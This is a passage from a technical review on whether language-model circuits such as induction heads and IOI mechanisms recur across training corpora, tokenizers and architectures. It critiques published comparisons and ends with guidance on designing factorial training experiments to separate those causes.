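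Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each head in BLOOM, a multilingual model, was active on the task. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an unrelated English one. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) similarly compares languages within each model, using subject–verb agreement. In such studies, one training run produced the heads for every language, so the results can't show whether separately trained models would learn the same mechanisms.

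Comparing two languages within one model can suggest where models trained on each language alone would differ. English verbs change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs do not. When Zhang and colleagues removed the last few feed-forward layers of a small Qwen model, its accuracy at choosing the English past tense fell from 97% to 47%. On the matching Chinese task, the share of prompts on which it ranked the right verb first barely changed, from 25% to 24%. A model trained only on Chinese probably wouldn't develop the part of the mechanism that handles past-tense forms.

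### What loss curves show about the corpus

Changing the language changes the tokenizer as well as the corpus. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing models that differed in only one of corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next.

A loss-to-loss curve shows how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. Each saved checkpoint gives one point, with its loss on the first text on the horizontal axis and its loss on the second on the vertical axis. As training continues, both losses usually fall and the points trace out a curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the curves roughly follow

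L₂ ≈ K(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two texts, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants.

A model moves along the same curve when a change only makes it better or worse overall, as doubling the amount of training usually would. It moves to a different curve when the change makes it better at one kind of text relative to the other.

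Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models with around 420 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. They used either GPT-2's tokenizer or one with 128,000 entries. Including released models, they compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They lacked the resources to train every combination, so they could not fully test whether the effect of one factor depends on the others.

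Changing the corpus shifted the curves substantially, changing the tokenizer usually shifted them slightly, and changing the architecture had very little effect. The table gives examples from models trained on about 8 billion tokens. For MMLU (exam questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), the figure is the model's loss on the right answer.

| Model | Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on MMLU | Loss on PIQA |
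|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

All four models predict FineWeb-Edu, which none of them trained on, about equally well. The models trained on the Pile naturally predict the Pile much better. The two question sets, MMLU and PIQA, are more informative because neither is a sample of a training corpus. The Pile models do better on MMLU, and the C4 models do better on PIQA. Replacing Llama with Mamba makes little difference except on MMLU, where the two C4 models differ by 0.29.

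The tokenizer result has an exception. Some released Llama models trained on FineWeb fell on noticeably different curves from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models. The released models use the same vectors for input embeddings and for scoring the next token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this could explain the difference, but they did not test it.

These results leave open whether the corpus determines a model's circuits, because loss averages over many kinds of prediction. As an invented example, suppose two models can predict 20% of the tokens in a text by copying, and both have a loss of 1.0 on those tokens because they have the same induction circuit. On the other 80%, one has a loss of 3.2 and the other 4.8 because they have learned different words and facts. Despite their identical induction circuits, their average losses would be 2.76 and 4.04, about as far apart as the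 two Llama models' losses on the Pile.

Models on the same curve can also differ internally. Pythia and Mamba, for example, store the information for copying in different places. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call it an open question whether models with similar curves have similar representations.

### Suites that vary only the corpus

Researchers who want to compare circuits across corpora can use models others have already trained. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such collection, with 1,050 models. It includes models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 corpora with three seeds per corpus. The seeds show how much models differ when the corpus stays the same.

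Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can be used to predict which corpus will produce the best large model. In about 80% of corpus pairs, the corpus that gave better benchmark scores at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed the same models, also using benchmark scores, and neither study examined mechanisms.

The 25 corpora amount to far fewer than 25 independent cases. Five are versions of Dolma 1.7, four of them with some part removed, such as code or Reddit posts. Three more mix Dolma with DCLM in different proportions, and several others are differently filtered versions of DCLM or RefinedWeb. If a circuit appeared in models trained on each of the 25, we could reasonably conclude that it survives common choices about filtering and mixing English text, but we would have much less reason to conclude that it doesn't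 depend on web text.

The overlap is still useful for testing specific explanations. For instance, if LaTeX and XML make induction heads form earlier, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, the heads should form later in models trained on the versions of Dolma without code or mathematics.

Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three full training runs per corpus. At other sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third seeds after 25% of the planned computation. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* notes that the released checkpoints for the 750-million-parameter models end at about 41% of their token budget. Comparisons at those sizes need to use the same point in training, or a difference in training time could be mistaken for one between corpora or seeds.

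Restricting a corpus to openly licensed text changes how its contents are selected. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and transcribed videos. They used it to train two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model.

Despite its licensing rules, the Common Pile shares several types of source with the Pile, including arXiv papers, PubMed Central articles, patents, court opinions and Ubuntu chat logs. Comma has its own 64,000-entry tokenizer, but it uses Llama 3.2's rules for splitting text before merging. Both models therefore split long numbers into groups of three digits, which could explain any similarity in how they represent numbers.

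In a cleaner experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, including the Pile, FineWeb and the mixture they had made for Comma. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer. The Comma mixture gave the best results on tests of academic knowledge but was worse than the Pile and FineWeb on several tests of common sense. Like DataDecide, the experiment compared only benchmark scores, but the same design would work for comparing circuits.

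### Models trained on historical text

Nearly every corpus described so far contains recent web pages, and even models trained on different pages may learn from text that older models generated. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask how much of what researchers know about language models is really about the web. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases.

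Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation. They offer it for controlled comparisons on their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The two models perform similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie does worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap.

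Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the twins' circuits. One result suggests that talkie can copy unfamiliar sequences. Given examples of code that included a Python function for shifting every letter of a message forward, it wrote the function that shifts them back by reproducing the original with a plus sign changed to a minus. Python did not exist until decades after 1930, so talkie probably learned from ordinary prose how to copy. An induction circuit is an obvious candidate for the mechanism, but the output alone can't confirm it.

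Historical text introduces its own confounds. The corpus had to be transcribed from paper, and standard transcription software makes many mistakes. In a controlled test, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription errors also break up the reliably repeated word pairs that induction heads need. If these heads formed later in talkie than in its twin, poor transcription might explain the delay better than the age of the text.

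Some later text also got through the filters, so Talkie can give a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations. This would matter more for a study of how models recall modern facts than for a study of copying or grammar. Levine and colleagues do not say whether the twins use the same tokenizer, so researchers would also need to check that.

The chat version of talkie is a poor choice for these comparisons. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Any habits it shares with modern chatbots could come from those models.

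Other groups have trained models on even older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. A circuit that appeared in all of them would not depend on web text. But their developers probably used many of the same digitised books, in which case the models would still be weak as independent cases.

### Three degrees of difference

Two corpora can be different samples from one source, text from different sources in one language, or text in different languages. Each kind of comparison supports a different universality claim.

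In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on data from one source, varying only the seed, the data order or the subset used. The models' output distributions differed but became more similar during training. Although the title refers to mechanisms, these measurements compare the models' predictions, not the computations that produce them.

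If circuits match across models trained on different samples of one source, they don't depend on particular documents. This supports a claim about models trained on that source, such as "models trained on the Pile form this circuit". The circuit could still depend on a peculiarity of the source, because any large random sample of the Pile will contain the same mix of subjects, formatting and truncated mathematics problems.

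Comparing models trained on different English sources can support a claim about English text, but some pairs of sources test it much more strongly than others. C4 and FineWeb come from the same web archive, so a match between models trained on them mainly shows that a circuit forms under both filtering methods. A match between talkie and its modern twin would be much stronger evidence, because pre-1931 books and modern web pages differ in subject, style and formatting. Both corpora still share English grammar, the alphabet and a decimal number system, so even this match would not show that a circuit forms in models trained on other languages.

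Comparing different languages can support a claim about natural-language text in general. Zhang and colleagues' match between English and Chinese is one example. Fittschen and colleagues provide another kind of evidence. They trained models on 100 million words of a first language and then on 30 million words of English. The average perplexity was 70.9 for models that started with English, 77.9 for German and 78.9 for Turkish, compared with 90.2 for models that skipped the first stage. Starting with German or Turkish therefore gave about 60% of the benefit of starting with English.

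Fittschen and colleagues traced most of the English benefit to the induction circuit. Copying the first layer and six attention heads of the English-trained model into an otherwise random network gave 79% of the benefit, while copying the first layer with six random heads gave only 37%. They then built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the English-trained model but none of its weights. This version gave the full benefit, so the useful part of the circuit contained no knowledge of English.

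They did not repeat these transplants with the German and Turkish models. The same circuit probably explains much of those models' benefit too, but transplanting their heads in the same way would test this directly.

Matches across languages are also limited evidence, because corpora in different languages still overlap. People write about many of the same things in every language, large corpora contain translations, and most web text uses the same digits. Two languages are also a tiny sample of the thousands in use. A circuit found in English and Chinese models may be missing from a model of a language that marks the recipient of an action with a word ending, because that model could use the ending to identify the recipient.

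A mismatch across languages is harder to interpret than a match. If a Chinese model lacked a circuit found in an English one, the cause could be the language, the subjects people write about or the way the tokenizer splits Chinese. A shared multilingual tokenizer would not rule out tokenization as the cause, because it would still use mostly different tokens for the two languages and might split one into smaller pieces. A researcher could estimate the tokenizer's effect by training several Chinese models on the same text with different tokenizers.

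## Comparisons of released model families

Few researchers can afford to train language models just to compare their circuits. Most download finished models from several developers and look for the same mechanism in each. If a mechanism appears in both Pythia and Llama, it appears despite differences in corpus, tokenizer, design and training recipe, so the match is stronger evidence of convergence than a match between two sizes of Pythia. But because all these things differ at once, any of them could explain why Llama has a circuit that Pythia lacks. The random seed could also explain it, because developers rarely release more than one training run of a model.

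### Two code models and two programming languages

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops, imports and type definitions. For each element, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that use it properly and another in which its keyword only appears in a comment, a string or a variable name. If A is the set of neurons active in every prompt of the first set, and B the same for the second, then

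concept fraction = (neurons in A but not in B) / (neurons in A)

A high fraction means that many of the neurons respond to the loop itself and not merely to the word "for".

Largely the same elements have high fractions in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' fractions was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Wilam concludes that the task determines which elements get dedicated neurons.

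The Python correlation could arise simply because both models have lower fractions for built-in names, such as "list" and "range", than for other elements. These names make up 34 of the 58 Python elements and have the lowest average fraction in both models. If both models ranked all 34 below the other 24 and ordered the elements within each group at random, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73, higher than the one Wilam found. The real groups overlap, so this doesn't show that the models disagree within them, but correlations within each group would be more informative. The objection is weaker for Rust, where the groups have similar averages.

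Wilam also suggests that the fraction depends mostly on how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" and "if" are common English words, and Rust's stricter syntax makes their role in code easier to recognise. If ambiguity is the main factor, any two models trained on code and English should produce similar rankings, whether or not they share documents. Similar rankings would count as convergence in a claim about such models, but they would be little evidence about whether the models process a loop in the same way.

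The layers where the concept fraction peaks differ much more. In Qwen, the peak is around layer 19 of 28 for Python and around layer 17 for Rust, but in DeepSeek it is at layer 6 or 7 of 32 for both languages. Wilam describes this as a gap of 12 to 13 layers, which matches the reported peaks for Python, but the gap for Rust is 10 to 11 layers.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Wilam counts a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.5, and uses this threshold in every layer of both models, although activation scales can differ considerably between layers and models. For the six simple Python keywords that Wilam examines most closely, DeepSeek's circuits are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layer 6 or 7 is a ratio between very small numbers. In Qwen, a simple classifier could tell proper uses from stray keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy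 at every layer, so the information is also present before the late layers where the fraction peaks.

Wilam calls the location of the circuits "model-determined", but explains that the term covers any difference between the two training runs, including corpus, architecture and starting weights. The experiment does not separate these factors. The models' training histories also differ, since Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder by training an existing general model further, whereas DeepSeek trained its model from scratch.

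The paper describes the models as trained on different data, but the code in that data probably overlaps a great deal. DeepSeek reports that its code came from public GitHub repositories created before February 2023, and Alibaba reports the same source with a cutoff of February 2024, so every repository in DeepSeek's pool also met Alibaba's cutoff. The two companies filtered the code separately and have not released the results, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. The agreement in rankings is good evidence that the choice of developer matters little, but weak evidence that the choice of code matters little.

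*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, the study of how models compare two numbers, found a similar difference in location between Qwen models and other families. Its task adds a complication that Wilam's mostly avoids. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so Qwen has to make a different comparison from a model whose tokenizer keeps longer numbers whole.

### Four tasks in three models

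*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, by Yongzhong Xu, makes the strongest case against shared circuits. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, series continuation (such as days of the week), and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and has to recall one person's city.

Xu first selected attention heads by where they attend. In IOI, for example, name-mover candidates attend to the correct name and inhibition candidates to the repeated one. Xu then replaced the selected heads' outputs with their average over many prompts and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the group of heads Xu identifies as most important and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

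| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | Inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | No group above 1 point | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Series | Heads selected for the task, −38 | Heads selected for the task, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads selected for the task, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

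Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells have the same main group of heads with an effect of similar size. The last row is probably an exception. OLMo's accuracy on variable binding was 79% before the intervention and OLMoE's was 91%, so removing the previous-token heads reduced each model's accuracy by about 41% of its original value.

Naming only the most important group of heads also hides some agreement on IOI. Removing inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo, but they rank second in Pythia, where previous-token heads matter more. In OLMoE, removing the inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead in raw score over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95. All three models therefore rely on inhibition heads to some extent, as did the English and Chinese models that Zhang and colleagues compared.

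Other cells are hard to interpret. In OLMo, removing five random heads from the same layer as the series heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, so a large part of the 81-point drop reflects how fragile that layer is. Pythia gets only 49% on variable binding, and removing the heads that Xu first selected for this task raised accuracy to 86%. The −16 in the table comes from a second selection, which left out heads that mainly attend to the first token of the prompt.

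The remaining differences are substantial. Removing previous-token heads lowers IOI accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raises it by 6 in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. The tokenizer can't explain this, because all three models use nearly the same vocabulary, although Xu lists three tokenizer families. A difference between seeds could explain it, since Xu studied one training run of each model and acknowledges that the main group of heads might change with the seed.

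In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, previous-token heads are the most important group on three of four tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build other computations on top of these heads. This argument relies on OLMo as a control with the same training data but no experts. Xu's table lists OLMo's training data as "DCLM-aligned" and OLMoE's as DCLM, but the Allen Institute describes the corpus of this OLMo release, from July 2024, as an improved version of Dolma. OLMoE's corpus combines DCLM with parts of Dolma, and OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, compared with about 3 trillion for OLMo. The pattern could therefore also come from the corpus or the amount of training, and with only three models, anything unique to OLMoE would explain it equally well.

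Xu's procedure is open to question because its result for a smaller model conflicts with other findings. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, barely above guessing, and concludes that models first become able to solve the task at around a billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues measured 99.5% for GPT-2 small, and Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M learns the task.

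The model that failed may have been a GPT-2-sized model trained on FineWeb rather than OpenAI's GPT-2. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists FineWeb among its training corpora, and OpenAI released GPT-2 years before FineWeb existed. If Xu did test OpenAI's model, something went wrong in the measurement. The baselines for the three larger models look sound, since each model ranks the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. The GPT-2 result is a reason to discount Xu's claim about scale and to replicate the rest independently, but it doesn't by itself overturn the comparison of the larger models.

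Simpler circuits vary less. Using the same procedure, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found a small induction circuit of three to six heads in every model it tested, including models trained on the Pile, FineWeb and DCLM. Removing the circuit damaged copying each time. Xu's two papers together suggest that model families share basic components but differ in how much each task relies on them.

### Repeated tokens in nineteen models

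With a larger set of families, researchers can test which shared item best predicts agreement. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* gives each model a single token twice and records the model's most probable next token. If this differs from the repeated token, the study calls it the destination. The agreement between two models is the share of tokens for which they have the same destination.

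On average, agreement was 0.2031 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families. The corresponding increase for models with the same tokenizer was only 0.1205. The pattern of destinations was enough to match ten of twelve models to their own family (83%, compared with 14% by chance).

These figures do not isolate the effect of the family's design. The twelve models trained on the Pile are the only ones in the study with another member of their family, so every same-family pair also shares a corpus, while many of the other pairs do not. The shared corpus could account for some of the 0.2031. The tokenizer figure has a similar problem, because models in the same family usually share a tokenizer too.

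Comparisons among the models trained on the Pile avoid the first problem. The table shows how often each agreed with Pythia-410M.

| Compared with Pythia-410M | Agreement | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights at lower numerical precision | 0.71 | Same |
| Pythia-410M trained on the Pile without duplicates | 0.64 | Same |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.39 | GPT-2's |
| Mamba 370M | 0.35 | Same |
| RWKV-4 430M | 0.34 | Same |

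Replacing destinations with random ones of similar frequency would give an agreement of about 0.14. Models from other families agree with Pythia more than that, but much less than a second Pythia model does. A shared corpus is therefore not enough to produce high agreement on this measure, even with a shared tokenizer. GPT-Neo agrees with Pythia slightly more than Mamba and RWKV do, despite its different tokenizer, perhaps because it is also a transformer. But the difference is small, and GPT-Neo is a much smaller model.

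The study measures outputs on very unusual input, and two models could reach the same destination by different computations.

### Features compared within families

The usual score for matching sparse autoencoder (SAE) features across models requires a shared tokenizer, which is a practical obstacle to comparing model families. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) describes its results as evidence of universality across various language models, but its main comparisons are between models of the same family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). The transformer and Mamba models that Wang and colleagues compared differ more in architecture, but they share both a training corpus and a tokenizer.

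Lan and colleagues tested whether two models arrange their features similarly, which is possible even if the individual features point in different directions. They paired each feature in one model with the most strongly correlated feature in the other, and measured how well the paired sets line up using a score that ignores rotation and is 1 for a perfect match. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. A stricter score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195.

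These numbers describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top-activating word in common, and pairs in which several features matched the same partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons, but only 7% in the comparison between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which scored 0.3. Lan and colleagues therefore found similar arrangements among features that already respond to the same words.

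Shared training could easily explain that. Google trained both Gemma 2 models to imitate the output probabilities of a larger model, so they share a teacher, a tokenizer and a developer. The comparison between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B is a somewhat better test, because the models belong to different generations. Groups of features for emotions and for people matched well there (0.60 and 0.66). The group for countries, which had scored 0.72 in the Pythia comparison, scored 0.39, too close to the scores of random pairings to be statistically significant. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied similar models with the same tokenizer.

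### Arguments for discounting shared data

Researchers who compare released models know that the models' training data overlap, and some argue that the overlap can't explain their results. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* gives three such arguments but concedes that completely independent training data is unattainable for today's large models.

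The study compares 19 language models and 25 vision models by the directions between inputs. It first rotates one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, using one set of inputs, and then tests the match on new ones. If a and b are the two models' activation vectors for inputs i and j, the score is

cos(a(i) − a(j), b(i) − b(j))

The score is 1 if the change from the first input to the second has the same direction in both models. For pairs of language models, it averaged 0.73 on individual captions and 0.91 on concepts such as "dog" and "cat", each represented by an average over many examples.

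The first argument is that vision models and language models agree too, although one kind learns from images and the other from text. Their average scores were 0.31 on captioned photographs and 0.49 on concepts. Captions in the vision models' training data don't seem to explain the agreement, since DINO, which learns from images alone, scored 0.306 with Llama 3 8B, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions, scored 0.311.

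This is good evidence that some of the agreement comes from outside any text corpus. But two language models agree more than twice as much on captions as a language model and a vision model do. The extra 0.42 could come from shared text, shared design or simply the fact that both language models receive identical captions, while a vision model receives a photograph. The argument also applies only to broad similarities of meaning. A vision model has no IOI circuit, so its agreement with language models can't show whether they would form that circuit on a different corpus.

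The second argument is that agreement persists between models trained on very different data. MAE, a vision model trained on ImageNet, had an agreement score of 0.38 with a version of CLIP trained on images and text from the web. The average for vision models was 0.45, but MAE was also much smaller than CLIP and had a different training objective. The study also reports that the choice of dataset made little difference among vision models with the same objective. This is the most direct evidence in the paper against the shared-data explanation, and a similar comparison for language models would be valuable.

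The third argument is that randomly initialised models score near zero. This shows that architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement, but it can't show whether shared data does, because these models haven't been trained on any data.

Even as a test of architecture, the untrained baseline gives different results with different similarity scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with Google's FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, centered kernel alignment (CKA) was about 0.81 for untrained versions of the models and below 0.02 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for the trained versions, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at 0.05 to 0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the strange CKA result to a few very large activations that dominate the score.

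Models that were trained on a task but failed to learn it offer another control. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* found moderate CKA between different architectures even when all of them performed near chance on artificial tasks. These models have no solution to share, so the similarity may come from the structure of the data or from shared shortcuts.

Cárdenas Piepereit leans towards shared data statistics as the explanation for much of the agreement between language models. The main evidence is a test on 12 pairs of words with related topics and 12 pairs of synonyms. Related words had unusually similar activations at every tested layer in both Qwen2 and Mistral 7B, while synonyms had them at every tested layer only in Mistral. This would be expected if the models mostly learned which words occur together, because related words often appear near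 each other in text, whereas a writer usually picks one synonym or the other.

The test is small, and it measures similarity within each model, so it is indirect evidence about why models agree with each other. Words for related things occur together partly because the things themselves do, so the result also fits both sides of the dispute. Michaelov and colleagues' results with word counts from a second corpus suggest that such statistics needn't come from shared documents.

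Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether one model could use another's activations. A small network learned to translate activations between models. For three pairs of decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right, it picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. Inserting the translated activations while the second model was writing had a detectable effect in only one pair, Qwen2 to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where the output resembled the intended question in 23% of trials, compared with none for a control question. Both attempts to influence Mistral failed, although the translation into its activations had worked as well as the others.

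## How to design a study that separates the causes

Released models usually differ in so many ways at once that comparing them can't show why they agree. Researchers who train their own models can choose the differences, and at small sizes this is cheap. A study that separates the causes takes six steps:

1. State the scope of the claim. "Transformers trained on English text solve indirect object identification (IOI) by suppressing the repeated name" implies that the corpus, tokenizer and seed should vary, while the language can stay fixed.
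2. Decide what will count as the same mechanism before looking at any results.
3. Choose the factors to vary, and at least two versions of each.
4. Train models that combine these versions or, failing that, select released ones.
5. Measure agreement between the models, along with the agreement between untrained models and between repeated measurements of one model.
6. Estimate how much each shared factor adds to the agreement.

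The second step matters because the choice of measure can change the answer. When Trott repeated the Pythia analysis with another measure of previous-token attention, the timing results held but the position results did not. Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures of induction and found that copying accuracy rises slightly later than the others, because it improves only once the right token becomes the model's top prediction. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can find either a match or a mismatch. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* avoided this by specifying its analysis of the DataDecide models before reading any of their accuracy scores.

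### A factorial design

In a factorial design, researchers train models with every combination of the factors. Two corpora, two tokenizers and two architectures make eight combinations, and three seeds for each make 24 runs.

A study can instead start from one baseline and change one factor at a time, as Fu and colleagues mostly did. This design can miss effects that depend on another factor. When they changed two factors together, the best optimizer depended on the architecture, so testing only the transformer would have led to recommending the wrong optimizer for Mamba-2.

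A factorial design also estimates each effect more precisely from the same number of runs. With 24 runs, a one-at-a-time study has four conditions of six runs each, so it estimates each effect by comparing six runs with six. The factorial design compares 12 with 12, which halves the variance of the estimate.

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to compute the update. Training a model with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, and 24 such runs take 4.3 × 10^20. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. If the runs achieve 40% of that, each takes 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 GPU-hours, and all 24 take 300 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the total is $900.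 A sensible budget would be two or three times as much, because small models often use the hardware less efficiently, and failed runs and the circuit analysis cost extra.

### Choosing the factors and fixing the rest

The two corpora should differ as much as the scope of the claim allows. For a claim about English, for example, one corpus could be modern web pages and the other books published before 1931.

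Tokenizers are harder to vary independently of the training data, because each is fitted to a corpus. If a researcher builds one tokenizer from each training corpus, two models with the same tokenizer share some of that corpus's statistics even if they were trained on different text. It is better to build both tokenizers from a third corpus with different splitting rules, although that corpus then influences both vocabularies.

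The two vocabularies should also be the same size. Of the 320 million parameters in Fu and colleagues' transformer, 131 million are embeddings for Llama 3's large vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary would need only about 51 million, so switching tokenizers would also shrink the model by a quarter.

Batch size and context length need to stay fixed because they affect when induction heads form. The models can train on the same number of tokens or the same text, but usually not both, so the researcher has to match one in the main runs and the other in a few extra runs.

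Every run should have its own starting weights and data order. Şahin and colleagues found a hint that starting weights influence where induction heads form. They took one layer's output from a partly trained model that already had previous-token heads and inserted it into the untrained model with the same starting weights. Some heads in later layers then attended slightly more like induction heads, with the highest score rising from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were among the model's top five on the same measure at the end of training. If two runs share starting weights, their induction heads could form in the same positions for that reason.

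A study of when a mechanism forms needs early checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues could not use OLMo because its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads emerge. Their rule, applied to Fu and colleagues' batch settings, predicts that induction heads start to emerge around update 800 of 19,000. Saving a checkpoint every 100 updates until about update 3,000 should capture this.

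### Estimating the effects

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the researcher finds the IOI circuit in each run and describes it by the roles of its components and the connections between those roles, because head numbers don't correspond across seeds. Overlap is again the share of connections that two circuits have in common, and circuits with randomly assigned roles overlap by 0.20. The table covers only pairs of models with the same architecture, because a transformer's components have no exact counterparts in a model like Mamba.

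| Shared by the two models | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and tokenizer | 24 | 0.80 |
| Corpus only | 36 | 0.65 |
| Tokenizer only | 36 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 36 | 0.50 |

Sharing the corpus adds 0.25 when the models also share a tokenizer (0.80 − 0.55) and 0.15 when they don't (0.65 − 0.50), for an average of 0.20. Sharing the tokenizer adds 0.15 when the models share a corpus and 0.05 when they don't, for an average of 0.10.

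The interaction is the difference between the two corpus effects, 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which is also the difference between the two tokenizer effects. It could arise if part of the circuit handles names that are common in one corpus and that one tokenizer splits in a particular way. Two models would then need the same corpus and the same tokenizer to share that part.

Because of the interaction, the results of a one-at-a-time study also depend on the baseline. A researcher who starts from models that share everything would attribute 0.25 to the corpus and 0.15 to the tokenizer, a total of 0.40. But removing both lowers the overlap by only 0.30.

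Models that share neither corpus nor tokenizer overlap by 0.30 more than chance, compared with 0.60 for models that share both. At most half of the above-chance agreement could therefore be convergence, and some of that half may come from the shared architecture or from what the two corpora have in common. Comparing the 144 pairs with different architectures by function, instead of by matching components, would help test whether shared architecture contributes.

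### Why pairs of models are not independent

The 24 runs form 276 pairs, but each run belongs to 23 of them, so one unusual run affects 23 scores. Suppose each run has a quirk that raises or lowers all its overlaps, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each pair has independent random noise with the same standard deviation. Treating the 276 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.005 for the average overlap, but the correct figure is 0.021, about four times as large.

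Researchers can use two methods that treat each run, rather than each pair of runs, as the unit of evidence. They can leave out one run at a time, together with all its pairs, and see how much the result changes. To test whether the corpus matters at all, they can shuffle the corpus labels among runs with the same tokenizer and architecture, and recalculate the effect after each shuffle.

In a balanced design, quirks of this kind cancel out of the estimated effects because every run has the same weight in all four rows of the table. They remain in the estimates from a typical comparison of released models, where one family may supply most of the pairs that share a corpus.

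The 24 runs include only one pair of corpora, so the corpus effect of 0.20 might be quite different for other corpora. More seeds would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't add corpora. For a claim about English text in general, a better use of 24 runs would be six corpora, two tokenizers and two seeds with a single architecture, which gives 15 pairs of corpora.

### Removing the suspected cause

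A factorial design can show that the corpus matters, but not which of its features are responsible. A researcher who suspects a particular pattern can test it directly by removing it from the corpus and checking whether the mechanism still forms.

Aoyama and colleagues selected passages of natural text to vary the share in which a pair of tokens recurs. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not form. Above that level, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they appeared, but had no significant effect on when they appeared. Testing several levels is more informative than comparing text with and without the pattern, because a mechanism may need only a small amount of the pattern to form.

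A study can seldom remove a training signal completely. Şahin and colleagues trained a model without counting its errors on copyable tokens, but it could still learn something about copying from near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a space before it. A stricter version that also excluded similar tokens was 89% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences, compared with 66% for the first version. But the stricter version excluded errors on 52.5% of all tokens, so it probably lost other useful training too.

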